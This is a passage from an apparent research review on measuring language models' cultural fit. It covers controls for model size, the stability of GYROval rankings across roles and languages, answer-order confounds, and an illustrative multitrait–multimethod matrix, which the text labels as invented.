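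The same calculation shrinks the correlation between Indian opinion and NormAd's country condition from −0.73 to about −0.15. With eleven models, both results are very uncertain (intervals of −0.12 to 0.88 and −0.71 to 0.53). The rule-of-thumb score is also an imperfect stand-in because it comes from the same stories as the country score. Still, the calculation makes it doubtful that the negative correlations in the Indian data reveal anything about culture.

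*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used similar controls with 29 models to test whether MMLU, translated from English, can replace tests written in the local language. The translated test and a quiz about Swedish people and events ranked the models fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Yet once the researchers accounted for model size and language proficiency, the translated score did not significantly improve predictions of quiz scores. It still explained an extra 13% of the variation in scores on questions from Swedish entrance and licensing exams. The quiz was the only test with open-ended answers, so its format may explain some of the difference.

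The same procedure would work for survey scores and NormAd. A researcher would first predict NormAd scores from model size and general test results, then check whether adding the survey score improves the prediction. With only a dozen models, little information would remain after the controls to test this.

### Models' rankings in different roles

Didenko and colleagues built GYROval to measure how well one test agrees with itself when the setting changes, which is useful to know before comparing how a survey and a situated test rank models. GYROval has 224 short scenarios based on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and each scenario has two defensible options. A model's score is the share of times it picks the secular option on one axis or the emancipative (roughly, self-expressive) option on the other. The scores describe a model's leaning, not its fit with a country, and no people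 have taken the test.

Each scenario puts the model in one of four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, or judging another person's behaviour. The table shows the average rank correlation between models' positions when one feature changes. The number in brackets is the correlation that perfectly stable models would reach. It is below 1 for theme and role because each theme and role has its own scenarios.

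| What changes | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness setting | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
| English or Russian | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Theme, such as family or work | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

The researchers conclude that the ranking survives all four changes, since the agreement is always well above chance. The ranking is most stable at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th on the secular axis. The scores also changed with the role. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time as agents and 80% when judging someone else.

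Surveys and NormAd also put the model in different roles. If changing the role within one test lowers the rank correlation to 0.35 on the secular axis, a similar correlation between a survey and NormAd wouldn't prove that they measure different things.

The agreement in GYROval could also partly reflect the order of the answer options. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 items that could be classified, and the order never changed. A model that tends to pick the second option would rank high in every role and both languages, whatever its values. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but its records are incomplete.

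### Separating the subject from the format

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a method for telling whether two tests agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same format. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods each, then put all the correlations in a table called a multitrait–multimethod matrix.

Here, the traits could be how well a model fits a country on religion and on table manners, and the methods could be survey questions and situations. All the numbers in the matrix below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations across models.

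| | Religion, survey | Manners, survey | Religion, situation | Manners, situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion, survey | (0.85) | | | |
| Manners, survey | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Religion, situation | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.70) | |
| Manners, situation | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | (0.75) |

- Same trait, different methods: 0.45 for religion and 0.40 for manners. These should be clearly positive if the tests measure what their names say, which psychologists call convergent validity.
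- Different traits, different methods: 0.20 and 0.25. These should be lower, and they are. If general ability drove all four scores, they would be about as high as the rest.
- Different traits, same method: 0.60 for surveys and 0.55 for situations. These should also be lower than 0.45 and 0.40, but they are higher. In this example, a model's score depends more on the format than on whether the subject is religion or manners.

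A comparison of WVS questions on religion with NormAd stories on eating falls in the bottom-left cell, where the correlation is 0.20. The two tests differ in both trait and method, so their correlation should be low even if both are valid. Correcting for reliability raises it only to 0.25. A researcher who saw only this number could easily conclude that surveys are unrelated to behaviour in situations, although the correlation for religion across the two formats is 0.45, or 0.58 after correction.

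Real data suggest that format effects this large are plausible. Desai and colleagues tested what makes two benchmarks rank models alike, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or free text judged by a model) predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. None of these benchmarks tests cultural fit, and the researchers did not control for general ability.

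*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) kept the situations the same and changed only the format. Open models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote free answers. For each format, the researchers ranked the ten Schwartz values by how strongly the model favoured them. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. It was only 0.04 between the free answers and a general values questionnaire, which differed in content as well as format.

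The low figures for free answers may partly reflect noise, because programs had to infer the values from the text. One program detected no values in almost half the answers, while another detected several in nearly every one. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore don't claim that any model expresses the same values in all formats. Their study also concerns general values, not how closely a model's values match those of a country.

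Researchers already have much of the material for a real matrix on cultural fit: WVS questions on religion, Eriksson and colleagues' ratings of everyday behaviour, and NormAd's stories about eating. The hardest cell to fill is the one for religion in specific situations. Dang and colleagues have written dilemmas about religion, but so far only 65 Vietnamese participants have answered them, and a fair score would require answers from samples of people from many countries.
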